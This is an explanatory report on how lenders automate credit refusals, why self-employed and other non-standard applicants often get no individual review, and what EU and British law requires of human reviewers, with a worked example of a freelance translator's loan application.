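# Human review of automated credit refusals: whether self-employed and other non-standard applicants get individual assessment

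## How a credit application is decided and where a person can enter

A lender that receives a loan application has to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay and whether the repayments fit within the applicant's means. Bank staff used to do this by reading papers and talking to people. Software now does much of the work, and for some loans all of it. An automated refusal is one that a system makes without any person playing a meaningful part.

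Automated refusals matter most to non-standard applicants, people who lack the usual steady salary or long credit record. A freelancer with one bad year may have a good explanation for it, but somebody has to read her accounts to find it, because it won't appear in the income field of a form. In individual review, a person with the power to change the outcome examines one applicant's documents and circumstances. Staff doing quality-assurance sign-off instead approve a model, a process, a batch or a sample of decisions without examining each applicant's file. A lender that uses only sign-off can still truthfully say that people oversee its lending.

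People disagree about how much individual review applicants need, and each proposal places a person at a different point in the process. Some want a person to read every file before the lender refuses an application. Others think review on request is enough, and others would rather put the effort into testing the system.

### From application to decision

German lenders first ask about income and assets, spending, existing debts, maintenance obligations, marital status and employment, according to iff's *Automated credit advice* (2026), a legal study from a non-profit research institute in Hamburg. They regularly enter a lump sum for general living costs instead of the household's actual spending, but ask about unusual items such as school fees. The software also compares the answers with each other, so an applicant who owns no home and reports no rent has to explain why. The EU's banking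 authority found in a survey that a significant number of non-bank lenders appeared to gather information inadequately, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *European Banking Authority Reports on Creditworthiness Assessment Practices of Non-Bank Lenders* (2024).

The lender then obtains a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have handled their debts. In Germany this is usually Schufa. Its score reflects factors such as whether someone has repaid earlier loans and how many accounts, loans and credit cards they hold, according to *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), an article by the German financial supervisor BaFin on its own study of lenders' algorithms. Banks often add an internal rating based on a customer's account history. A common technique for such assessments is logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight, adds the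 weighted characteristics together and converts the sum into a probability that the borrower will default. The weights come from past loans, so the method works best for people who resemble past borrowers.

Lenders apply policy rules in addition to the score. Management writes these rules, and some allow no exceptions. At some banks, any negative credit bureau entry or a score below the minimum excludes the applicant, and iff notes that this applies to existing customers as well as new ones.

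In a simple affordability calculation, the lender divides a year's repayments on all debts, including the new loan, by yearly income and sets a limit on the ratio. An employee's income comes from a payslip, with little room for dispute, but a self-employed person's income depends on which year the lender looks at and what it counts as income, and those choices can decide whether the application is approved.

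The application ends in approval, refusal or referral. A referral is the system's transfer of an unclear case to a human analyst.

Lenders do not all follow this order. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for examiners at a US bank supervisor, notes that each bank decides how much weight to give scores and when in the process to use them. If a lender checks the score first, the remaining steps may never take place. A consumer adviser told iff that people occasionally report a bank checking their score at the start of an advice meeting and then ending the meeting. It is unclear whether this was bank policy or the habit of individual bank advisers. Some banks also query the credit bureau when a loan broker submits an application, and a negative entry stops the application at that point. Applicants stopped this early have submitted few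 or no documents for anyone to review.

### Green, yellow and red

*Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, gives the most detailed account of what happens next. It draws on 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders, and concentrates on German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. In the system it describes, software combines the bank's own data with the bureau score and shows the front-desk employee a traffic-light rating.

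Green means the employee should approve the loan, and the employee nearly always does. Yellow means the system has reached no clear result, and the file goes to a risk analyst. Red means refusal. A red file gets a second look at a higher level only if front-desk staff identify it as an exception or the customer expressly asks. Otherwise, a person might never read it.

The front-desk staff who tell applicants about a refusal can open the score and the data behind it, but the screen does not show these by default, and the experts said that staff seldom look. Staff have discretion only in yellow cases, where they can add a non-binding recommendation for the analyst.

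Yellow files, by contrast, get close attention from analysts, who typically decide one or two a day. The analysts see the automated rating along with everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and they appear largely free to disregard the rating.

This sends human effort to the cases where the software's result is uncertain, which is sensible, but the light depends only on the data in the fields. If the income figure is correct but misleading, the application comes out clearly red instead of borderline. The applicants who would gain most from human review may therefore be among the least likely to get it.

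None of these studies measured how common the arrangement is. Züger and colleagues warn that they saw only a small part of the industry and that practice elsewhere may differ. Some lending is more automated than their account suggests. BaFin found that some institutions run instalment loans fully automatically, in most cases with no employee involved unless the client is new. Many German banks, including most cooperative banks, pass consumer credit to a partner bank. iff describes that process as automated from data entry to decision, on software that the local branch cannot influence. Even these findings may understate how automated lending is. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026) report in *Automatisierte Kreditberatung für Privatkund:innen*, the German edition of the iff study, that they tried and failed to interview an online loan platform, the kind of business where one would expect the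 least human involvement.

For mortgages, by contrast, BaFin found no fully automated lending, because the rules on valuing property require expert appraisal. Even where a bank issues an online decision within minutes, employees verify the data and the collateral. These checks protect the bank against lending too much on a weak property. It is less clear that they help an applicant who fails on affordability, since a lender has little reason to value a house it will not finance.

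The sources also differ on what kind of software lenders use. The Berlin interviewees described fixed if-then rules and no machine learning, whereas BaFin says that automated lending decisions typically rest on machine learning techniques such as logistic regression. The difference is probably largely one of definition, because BaFin uses the term very broadly and a lender can apply a plain rule ("refuse below this score") to a score produced by a regression. It matters little to the applicant. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks meaningful human involvement, however simple the system.

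### Applicants who fit the form badly

Self-employed people have no salary to enter on a credit application. The nearest equivalent is taxable profit, which is their takings minus business expenses. Buying a laptop, a van or a training course lowers profit that year, but it has little bearing on what the owner can pay each month in an ordinary year. Accounts also arrive late, so the latest official figure may be more than a year out of date.

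Gig workers are paid by the delivery, ride or task, so their income varies from week to week, and it may come from several platforms at once. A lender that looks at three months of bank statements could see only a busy season or a slow one, and neither is a reliable guide to yearly income.

Recent migrants have trouble with the score because they often have a thin file, a credit record with too few entries to support a reliable score. Their record of paying rent and loans stays in another country. They are also likely to be new to the bank, so it has no account history for an internal rating. The bank can then find it hard to tell a careful borrower with a thin file from a careless one.

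A parent on leave has a low income now but often has a contract that guarantees a higher one on a known date. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a short summary of the Berlin project, lists changes in income due to parental benefits among the things that algorithms overlook. The same problem arises for anyone whose finances are about to change for a reason they can document. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bank adviser, in its own translation, on a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance offer: "From the machine's point of view, he currently has no income." The adviser explained that the man's pension would start in exactly ten months and the severance payment easily covered the gap, but no rating system could account for this.

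These applicants need to convey soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put in a data field, such as why their income fell last year. The same adviser complained that application websites and apps often have no free-text box where customers can explain their situation.

Non-standard applicants may still be poor risks, since some irregular incomes are fragile. Outcome data would be needed to show how often automated assessment misjudges these applicants. The narrower problem is that the system applies a pattern from many people to one person. The ICO cautions that what holds for a large part of the population may not hold for an individual.

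### Where a person can act

People shape the outcome before anyone applies. Management decides what counts as income, where to set the cap and which bureau entries exclude an applicant, and IT staff build these rules into the software. In Germany, BaFin requires human involvement in developing and validating models to remain recognisable and documented. A manager who changes the income rule for freelancers affects every freelancer who applies. But the manager reads no files, and approving the rule, however carefully, is quality-assurance sign-off.

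Data entry can matter just as much. The Berlin experts cited applicants' input errors as an obstacle to getting credit, and a front-desk employee who knows the form can prevent these errors. Online, applicants fill in the form alone. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only people who deal with the system, responsible for fitting their circumstances into fields they may not understand.

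Once the system refers a case, the analyst assesses the application from documents as well as a score. Lenders call this manual underwriting. The analyst may override the system's recommendation. A credit risk expert in the Berlin study said that analysts sometimes approve a loan despite a poor rating and sometimes refuse one despite a good rating.

How freely analysts do so depends on their job as well as the file. Züger and colleagues point out that an analyst who earns a bonus on loan volume may take more risk, while one who fears blame for a single bad loan may hesitate to contradict the software. Analysts may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. People also make their own generalisations. One adviser recalled proposing a business customer whose figures looked fine and hearing from the credit department that the bank did not lend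 in that sector because it had once had a default there. This judgement about a whole group may have rested on a single case, and it is hard to see why the customer should prefer it to a statistical score.

A person can also step in on a red case before the refusal takes effect. This is human involvement, meaning that a person takes part in the decision itself. In the Berlin study it happens by exception. An adviser remembered a couple on parental leave whose mortgage he had thought impossible, until a caseworker told him, "That's understandable. Just process it manually." Züger and colleagues consider this function important enough to name it the "special case handling role". It worked for that couple because they had an adviser who reached a colleague willing to depart from the standard process. An applicant with the same finances who used a phone app would have had no adviser and no such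 colleague to turn to.

After the refusal, the applicant can ask for a person to review the automated decision. European and British law protect this right to human intervention under certain conditions. But the applicant has to know that a review is possible. BaFin reports that banks do not tell clients when they use machine learning to process an application, and the Berlin researchers found that lenders vary widely in how precisely they explain a refusal. Someone told only that "the application was unsuccessful" cannot guess that a deductible purchase caused the refusal.

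In the final stage, internal auditors, outside auditors and supervisors check whether past lending decisions followed the law and the bank's own rules, often without reviewing individual cases. The FDIC's *Credit Card Lending*, a guide for examiners of American card lenders, says that reviewing individual accounts is impractical because there are so many and their balances are small. It directs examiners to policies, procedures and internal controls instead. A sample of refusals could reveal a bad rule and spare later applicants, but it doesn't help the person already refused unless the lender reopens the file. Repayment data will not reveal a mistaken refusal either because, as Züger and colleagues note, a lender can observe defaults only on loans it has granted.

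### A worked example

In an invented example, a freelance translator applies for a loan. Her taxable profit was 41,000 euros two years ago and 24,000 last year. Last year she took parental leave and bought equipment for 6,000 euros, which she deducted in full. With the new loan, her repayments would be 800 euros a month, or 9,600 a year. The lender caps repayments at 35% of the latest year's income.

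Under that rule, her ratio is 9,600 divided by 24,000, or 40%. The cap is a hard rule, so the light is red and her application is not referred. To pass, she would have needed an income of about 27,430 euros, roughly 3,430 euros more than the rule counts. She spent a good deal more than that difference on the equipment.

Now suppose a person reviews her accounts. The purchase is a single item with nothing like it the year before, so the reviewer adds the 6,000 euros back, which raises last year's profit to 30,000. The leave explains most of the remaining drop, and recent invoices show that she is working again. The reviewer therefore averages the two years' profits, which gives 35,500 euros and lowers the ratio to 27%.

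| Income figure | Euros a year | Repayments as share of income | Result under the 35% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year as filed | 24,000 | 40% | Refusal |
| Latest year with the purchase added back | 30,000 | 32% | Approval |
| Two-year average as filed | 32,500 | 29.5% | Approval |
| Two-year average with the purchase added back | 35,500 | 27% | Approval |

Either adjustment alone would have been enough, which should make the reader more comfortable with the result, but both still need evidence. If she replaces her equipment every other year, the purchase is a recurring cost and the reader should add back only part of it. If the recent invoices are missing, the reader has no evidence for the recovery assumed in the average.

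The outcome would be different if there had been no leave and no purchase, and profit had fallen from 41,000 to 24,000 euros because her main client left. The form would contain the same numbers, but the reviewer would find that a large share of the first year's invoices went to one company, that those invoices stopped, and that no new client has taken its place. The lower figure would then be the right one to use, so the ratio would stay at 40% and the reviewer would confirm the refusal.

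A person would still need to read the application if the lender rewrote its rule to use a two-year average. The translator who took leave would then pass at 29.5%, but so would the translator who lost her client, who probably cannot afford the loan. The two cases differ in why income fell, which neither version of the rule takes into account.

The translator who lost her client may receive the same letter whether an analyst read her file carefully or the refusal was automated. The difference shows in the review record, the stored evidence of who reviewed the file, what they looked at, what they concluded and why. If an analyst reviewed her file, the record would name the analyst, list the accounts and invoices the analyst read, and give the loss of the client as the reason for keeping the lower figure.

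## What European and British law asks of a human reviewer

Neither the EU nor the UK requires lenders to have a person read an application before refusing it. Both regulate refusals in which no person played a meaningful part, and both let the applicant have a person review the decision afterwards. The data protection rules on automated decisions apply in full if an employee only passes on the software's result, but most of them do not apply if an analyst really decides the case.

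Most of these rules come from data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain has its own version, the UK GDPR, and rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2026. The EU also gives private borrowers rights under consumer credit law, and its AI Act will add duties for companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness.

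### The ban in Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the wording suggests a right that the applicant must invoke. Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, a law firm's summary, lists three exceptions. A lender may decide by software alone if the applicant explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, or if EU or national law authorises it.

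A lender that relies on consent or on the contract to make an automated decision must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

Consent is an awkward basis for lending because it has to be free, and an applicant who can't get the loan without consenting has little choice. Lenders therefore have good reason to prefer the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be necessary for the contract. A strict reader could say that it never is, since bank clerks decided loan applications for generations. The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They accept that high volume can make routine human involvement impractical, but they expect the organisation to show that no less intrusive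 method would have worked.

Lenders may soon find this argument easier to make. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi, a digital rights group, said the change would weaken a key safeguard. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states dropped it from a draft of their first compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on the second compromise, restores part of the change. It keeps the ban and its limited exceptions but adds a recital (an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law) under which a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could also have made it.

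That would remove the best argument for the strict reading. Applicants would keep the right to have a person review a refusal afterwards, since, according to the note, the compromise preserves Article 22's character as a provision about people's rights.

The change isn't law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The April wording may have changed since. In April the Council's presidency wanted to delete a separate article on using personal data for AI, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the October text contains one. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22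 applies in its present form.

### When a person's part counts

The 2017 guidelines also cover staff who approve whatever the software produces. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result and has no real influence on it, the company is still deciding by software alone.

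In the traffic-light system that the Berlin researchers described, the analyst who decides yellow files probably meets this test, but the front-desk employee who announces a red result probably doesn't, because that employee has no discretion. Under the guidelines, a red refusal therefore looks solely automated, even though the applicant met a bank employee in person and may reasonably believe that a person made the decision.

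A harder case arises when a bank makes the final decision but nearly always follows a score from another company. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023 in a case about Schufa, the German credit bureau (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan because of a low score from Schufa. She asked Schufa for access to her data and for erasure. Schufa told her the score but withheld parts of the calculation as a trade secret, and pointed out that the banks make the lending decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is already a decision under Article 22.

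The Court held that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. As Matheson explains, the judges wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would not have to explain an automated decision to the applicant. The lender would have to, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the bureau calculates the score.

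The Court gave no figure for "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse "in almost all cases". Matheson thinks a score arguably falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. A lender's own figures would be good evidence of whether it does. Suppose two banks each receive applications from 1,000 people with low scores, and analysts approve 200 at one bank and three at the other. Both banks can say that a person signed every decision, but human review seems to make a significant difference only at the first.

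The ruling matters most at banks that refuse every applicant who scores below a minimum, even if an employee signs the refusal letter. A recent migrant with little credit history could easily score below that minimum.

It is less clear how much the ruling helps her. It makes the bureau responsible for an automated decision, so she can ask the bureau for human intervention. A reviewer there can correct a wrong entry but does not have her payslips, contracts or accounts, which the lender has or could ask for.

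Austria's data protection authority has since applied the ban to a credit agency, KSV1870, in a case involving an energy supplier that had turned a customer away (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority held that calculating the customer's risk score and sending it to the supplier was a prohibited automated decision. It restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more. The contract was for energy, not a loan, but the reasoning would fit a lender that relies on the same kind of score.

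### What the lender has to explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, because an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused can't tell a reviewer what the software missed. The Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because her creditworthiness was too low according to the agency's automated assessment.

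The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

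Using this style of explanation, the lender could briefly tell the freelance translator in the earlier example that it counted last year's taxable profit of 24,000 euros as her income, that her repayments would have come to 40% of it, and that she would have passed with an income of about 27,430 euros. She would then know to send the invoice for her equipment.

Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025), a law firm's analysis, interprets the ruling similarly. The explanation should let people understand the reasoning behind the decision and assess its fairness. A lender that applies a simple rule can easily provide this, but one that refuses applicants based on a credit bureau's score has to get part of the explanation from the bureau.

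### What Berlin and Hamburg punished

German regulators have fined two companies over automated refusals of credit card applications. Both were fined for failing to explain the refusals, not for leaving people out of the decision.

In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros for a lack of transparency about an automated decision, according to the commissioner's press release, BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023). Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, names the bank and reports that the software had rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income. When he asked for the reasons and the basis of the decision, the bank refused to tell him, which made it harder for him to challenge the result.

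According to the entry's description of the case, the regulator found that the bank had broken its duty to inform him on request, not that it had denied him a human reviewer. The entry also lists Article 22(3), the paragraph on human intervention, probably because he could hardly contest a decision that nobody had explained. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, made a similar point in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*: "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision." The fine is final and the bank has paid it, according to the dpa news agency report *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024).

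The Hamburg fine came in September 2025 and was larger, at 492,000 euros. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from the city's data protection commissioner, describes a financial company whose software refused credit cards to several customers despite their good creditworthiness. When they asked why, the company didn't give them the information the law requires.

The commissioner's annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, says the company's answers were so general that the applicants couldn't follow the decision. The commissioner expects a company to explain in understandable terms which criteria the system uses when it collects the data. If an applicant later asks, the company has to say which factors were decisive in that person's case. The commissioner argues that only then can the applicant use the rights to human review and to contest the decision.

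The company worked with the regulator on new wording for its refusals, which had to be understandable without giving away legitimate secrets. The regulator reduced the fine considerably for this cooperation, and the company accepted the fine.

These cases give lenders a strong reason to write better letters, but they deal much less with the quality of the review that follows. A lender could fix everything the Berlin and Hamburg authorities objected to and still send each complaint to an employee who spends a minute confirming the result.

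### New rights for private borrowers

The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), deals with review more directly. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write it into national law and must apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Consumer credits* (2023). The directive reaches borrowers through these national laws, so the exact wording and procedure depend on the applicant's country.

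Article 18 applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Its scope is much broader than that of Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. If an analyst refuses an applicant with a yellow file, the applicant has a right to human intervention under Article 18 because software produced the rating in the file. She has no such right under Article 22 if the analyst really made the decision.

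The consumer can request and obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Review of the assessment is useful to self-employed applicants because they usually dispute the income figure. A reviewer who checked only that 40% exceeds 35% would have reviewed the decision without reviewing the assessment.

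A lender that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and tell the consumer about the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. Fewer applicants will then miss out on a review because they didn't know software was involved, provided lenders comply.

Other parts of Article 18 affect what a reviewer should look at. The lender must assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other circumstances. It must verify this information appropriately, where necessary against independently verifiable documents, and keep it. It can't base the assessment on credit history alone, which should help a migrant who has little credit history. These rules don't require a person to read tax accounts before a refusal, but it is hard to see how a reviewer could check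 a disputed income figure without reading them.

The review doesn't entitle anyone to a loan. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed.

Article 18 also sets no deadline for the review, does not specify what training or authority the reviewer needs, and does not require a different person from the one who first refused. The information used in the assessment must not include special categories of data, which under the GDPR include health data, yet illness is one of the most common reasons for a freelancer's bad year. Article 18 does not specify what the reviewer should do if a freelancer uses her right to state her view and explains that she was in hospital for three months, and this gap could hurt the self-employed. A cautious lender might ask only for evidence that the interruption is over, such as new invoices, and leave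 the cause out of the file.

### Which self-employed borrowers have these rights

The Directive protects consumers, people who borrow for purposes outside their trade, business or profession. A self-employed person counts as a consumer when she borrows for a family car, but generally not for a delivery van. The Directive also excludes loans for buying land or buildings and credit of more than 100,000 euros.

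Data protection law protects living people, including sole traders, whatever their nationality and whatever the loan is for. It doesn't protect companies as such. If a freelancer's limited company applies for the loan, the lender's decision is about the company. She still has rights over data about herself, for example if the lender scores her as a guarantor, but she will find it harder to argue that the refusal was a decision about her.

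| Who borrows in the EU, and for what | Protection under GDPR Article 22 | Rights under Article 18 of the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trader, 15,000 euros for a family car | Yes | Yes |
| Sole trader, 15,000 euros for business equipment | Yes | Generally no |
| Sole trader, mortgage on a home | Yes | No |
| The freelancer's limited company, 15,000 euros for equipment | Generally no | No |

A sole trader who borrows for equipment is worse off than the table may suggest. Article 22 protects her only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If an analyst glanced at her accounts, misread them and refused her, she can't use Article 18 to demand another look, and Article 22 may not help either. Sole traders therefore have weaker rights when they borrow for work, although their accounts most need careful reading.

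### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk. Companies that build such systems will have to design them for human oversight, which includes helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias and letting them disregard or override an output. The systems must also log events automatically. Lenders that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. Financial institutions will keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

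The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but for credit scoring they now begin on 2 December 2027. The EU separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus because it had to extend the deadline quickly (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update*, 2026). It adopted them on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The new timetable also covers Article 26(11) (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). This provision requires lenders and other users to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them.

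Oversight in this sense is a duty to watch over a system, and it doesn't require anyone to read each refused applicant's file. A lender could probably comply by having trained staff who monitor results and can step in. The logs will help to reconstruct what the software did with an application, but they won't show whether a person read the applicant's accounts.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Clyde & Co points out that it can still help people whose cases fall outside Article 22, which could include the sole trader whom an analyst refused. The firm gave August 2026 as the starting date, but it wrote before the postponement. The right depends on the rules for high-risk systems,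 so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

Some lenders may fall outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, like the if-then rules in the Berlin study. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't exclude such software.

### Britain's rules since February 2026

In Britain, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, largely replaced the general ban with permission subject to safeguards. A British lender no longer has to show that the applicant consented or that deciding by software was necessary for the contract. It needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, and it must offer the safeguards.

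Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use special category data, such as health information. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), part of the British regulator's draft guidance, a company may make such decisions by software alone only in limited cases, for instance if it bases them entirely on the person's explicit consent. These conditions could apply to a lender if its software reads bank statements and picks up payments that reveal an illness.

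The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with a significant effect. But the draft guidance also says that a system applying a simple rule that a person has set is not making a decision of its own, and gives the example of a shop that has chosen which payment cards to accept. A lender might argue that its 35% cap is the same kind of rule. The comparison seems weak, because the lender's software has to work out something about the applicant from her finances before it can apply the cap, while the shop's system only recognises a type of card. The final guidance would be clearer if its examples included an affordability rule.

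Article 22A calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO gives five criteria for meaningful involvement:

- The person assesses the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome.
- The person is able to influence the outcome.
- The person has the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- The person has suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
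- The person takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive. The ICO wants staff to apply it to every decision about a person, not just in occasional spot checks, and the lender should record how staff were involved. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies. Entering the data doesn't count either. So neither the manager who wrote the income rule nor the employee who entered the translator's profit was meaningfully involved in refusing her.

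Lenders must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO is concerned that profiling is often complex, so a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge the result. For example, an analyst would find it harder to check a score built from years of spending data than to recalculate a repayment ratio.

The fifth criterion is the weak point for non-standard applicants. The data behind the translator's refusal were her profit, her repayments and the cap. An analyst with full authority could check all of these, find them correct and confirm the refusal without opening her accounts. Whether this would count as meaningful involvement depends on how broadly one reads "relevant", which the draft doesn't settle. A broad reading would include the documents from which the profit figure came.

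British law is clearer about reviews after a refusal. Under Article 22C, lenders must give applicants information about automated decisions made about them, and must let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) tells companies to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. The reviewer must also consider any further evidence the applicant provides. If the translator sends her equipment invoice and proof of her parental leave, the reviewer must consider them as well as the figure in the income field.

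The ICO warns companies not to confuse this intervention with human involvement in the original decision, which determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. An applicant refused by software alone can demand a human reviewer who considers her new evidence, but she has no such right under Article 22C if an analyst was meaningfully involved in the refusal, even if the analyst had less evidence than a later reviewer would have seen. EU consumers in her position can rely on Article 18 of the Directive, which doesn't apply in Britain.

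The ICO also wants British applicants to receive an explanation of the particular decision, rather than just a general notice about how the system works. For a loan, this might include what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the outcome was and which risk factors the system identified. The period can matter most to a self-employed applicant, because if she knows that the lender used only last year's accounts, she can ask it to consider the year before. When the lender announces the decision, it should also explain how to challenge it.

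All this guidance was still in draft in mid-August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The ICO had closed its consultation on 29 May and planned to publish the final version that summer. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow in 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. A lender that breaks the underlying rules already risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

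Once an applicant asks for a review, the lender must act without undue delay and within one month. It can take two further months if the request is complex, and a file with irregular income, two years of accounts and many invoices might well qualify. Even a successful review could come too late for a freelancer who needs a van for a job that starts next week.

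## The case for a person examining every file before a refusal

The most protective proposal would bar a lender from refusing an application until a person with the power to approve it had examined the applicant's documents. That person would confirm the software's result or override it. Software could still gather the data, calculate the score and approve loans on its own.

This would require more of lenders than EU or British law does, and many of the people whose arguments support it would accept less. Züger and colleagues point out that the European Commission has called human intervention in every decision cycle of an AI system "neither possible nor desirable". The proposal is more modest, because it leaves approvals to the software. It also works only in the applicant's favour. A financial researcher told the Berlin team about a lender that turns down even consumer loans with good figures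 if the employee has a bad gut feeling, but a reviewer who sees only refusals can't reject an application the software has approved.

### Facts that never reach the model

A model can use only the data it receives. If no field records that a parent on leave will soon return to full pay, an accurate model will make the same mistake as a crude one. The lender can add a field for parental leave, and probably should, but somebody has to foresee each circumstance before adding a field for it. The adviser who described the man with the severance payment acknowledged that a bank could build such circumstances into its system. It might do so after seeing enough similar cases, but the first few customers would still need a person to examine their files.

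One fact in a file can also change the meaning of another, as the translator's parental leave changed the meaning of her drop in profit. A person reading the file can notice this even if nobody has written a rule for that combination of facts.

Lenders accept the case for human review when the sums are large. BaFin says banks don't do corporate lending without human involvement, and bank experts told Züger and colleagues that people are even more involved in loans above about one million euros than in smaller ones. A freelancer's finances look more like a small company's than an employee's, yet a freelancer borrowing 15,000 euros for a car goes through a process designed for employees. Staff may take part in that process without assessing anything. BaFin says that in the largely automated instalment loan business, staff who deal with new clients document the rating, confirm the terms and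 enter them in the contract.

### What the Berlin researchers found

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from the Berlin study. The team first searched the literature and drafted a simple model of who and what takes part in a loan decision. Thirteen experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and other organisations then discussed the process at a roundtable, and the researchers refined the model. Finally, the team conducted the 13 interviews. The interviewees who didn't work for lenders included credit and debt counsellors and representatives of Schufa and BaFin. HIIG's *Human in the Loop*, the project's web page, dates the field analysis to between May and September 2024.

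The researchers coded the transcripts, grouped the 694 resulting codes into broader themes and used them to correct the model. The final model mapped the people, software and organisations involved, arranged by function and employer. The team found many people working in several connected processes, not the one person dealing with one machine recommendation they had expected. Front-desk advisers and risk analysts were closest to the individual decision. The team published the results as an academic paper and as *Human in the Loop im Feld der Kreditvergabe*, a practice report for the financial industry.

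Züger and colleagues used the map to test an existing list of the roles people have in automated systems. The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price had described nine, including correcting the system's errors, taking over when it fails, and being present to take the blame. Züger and colleagues argue that two things they saw in banks don't fit the list. When the system shows yellow, it passes an uncertain case to an analyst even though it hasn't failed, and the researchers would widen the takeover role to cover this. They also added a role called special case handling, because an adviser who starts a manual process for a customer who doesn't fit the form isn't correcting an output. The role requires the ability to recognise a case that the system can't process, and a mandate from the employer to treat it differently.

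The couple on parental leave got their mortgage application through this way. HIIG quotes the lesson that René Stephan, the adviser who told the story, drew from it: "As long as a human factor is involved, decisions outside the standard are possible."

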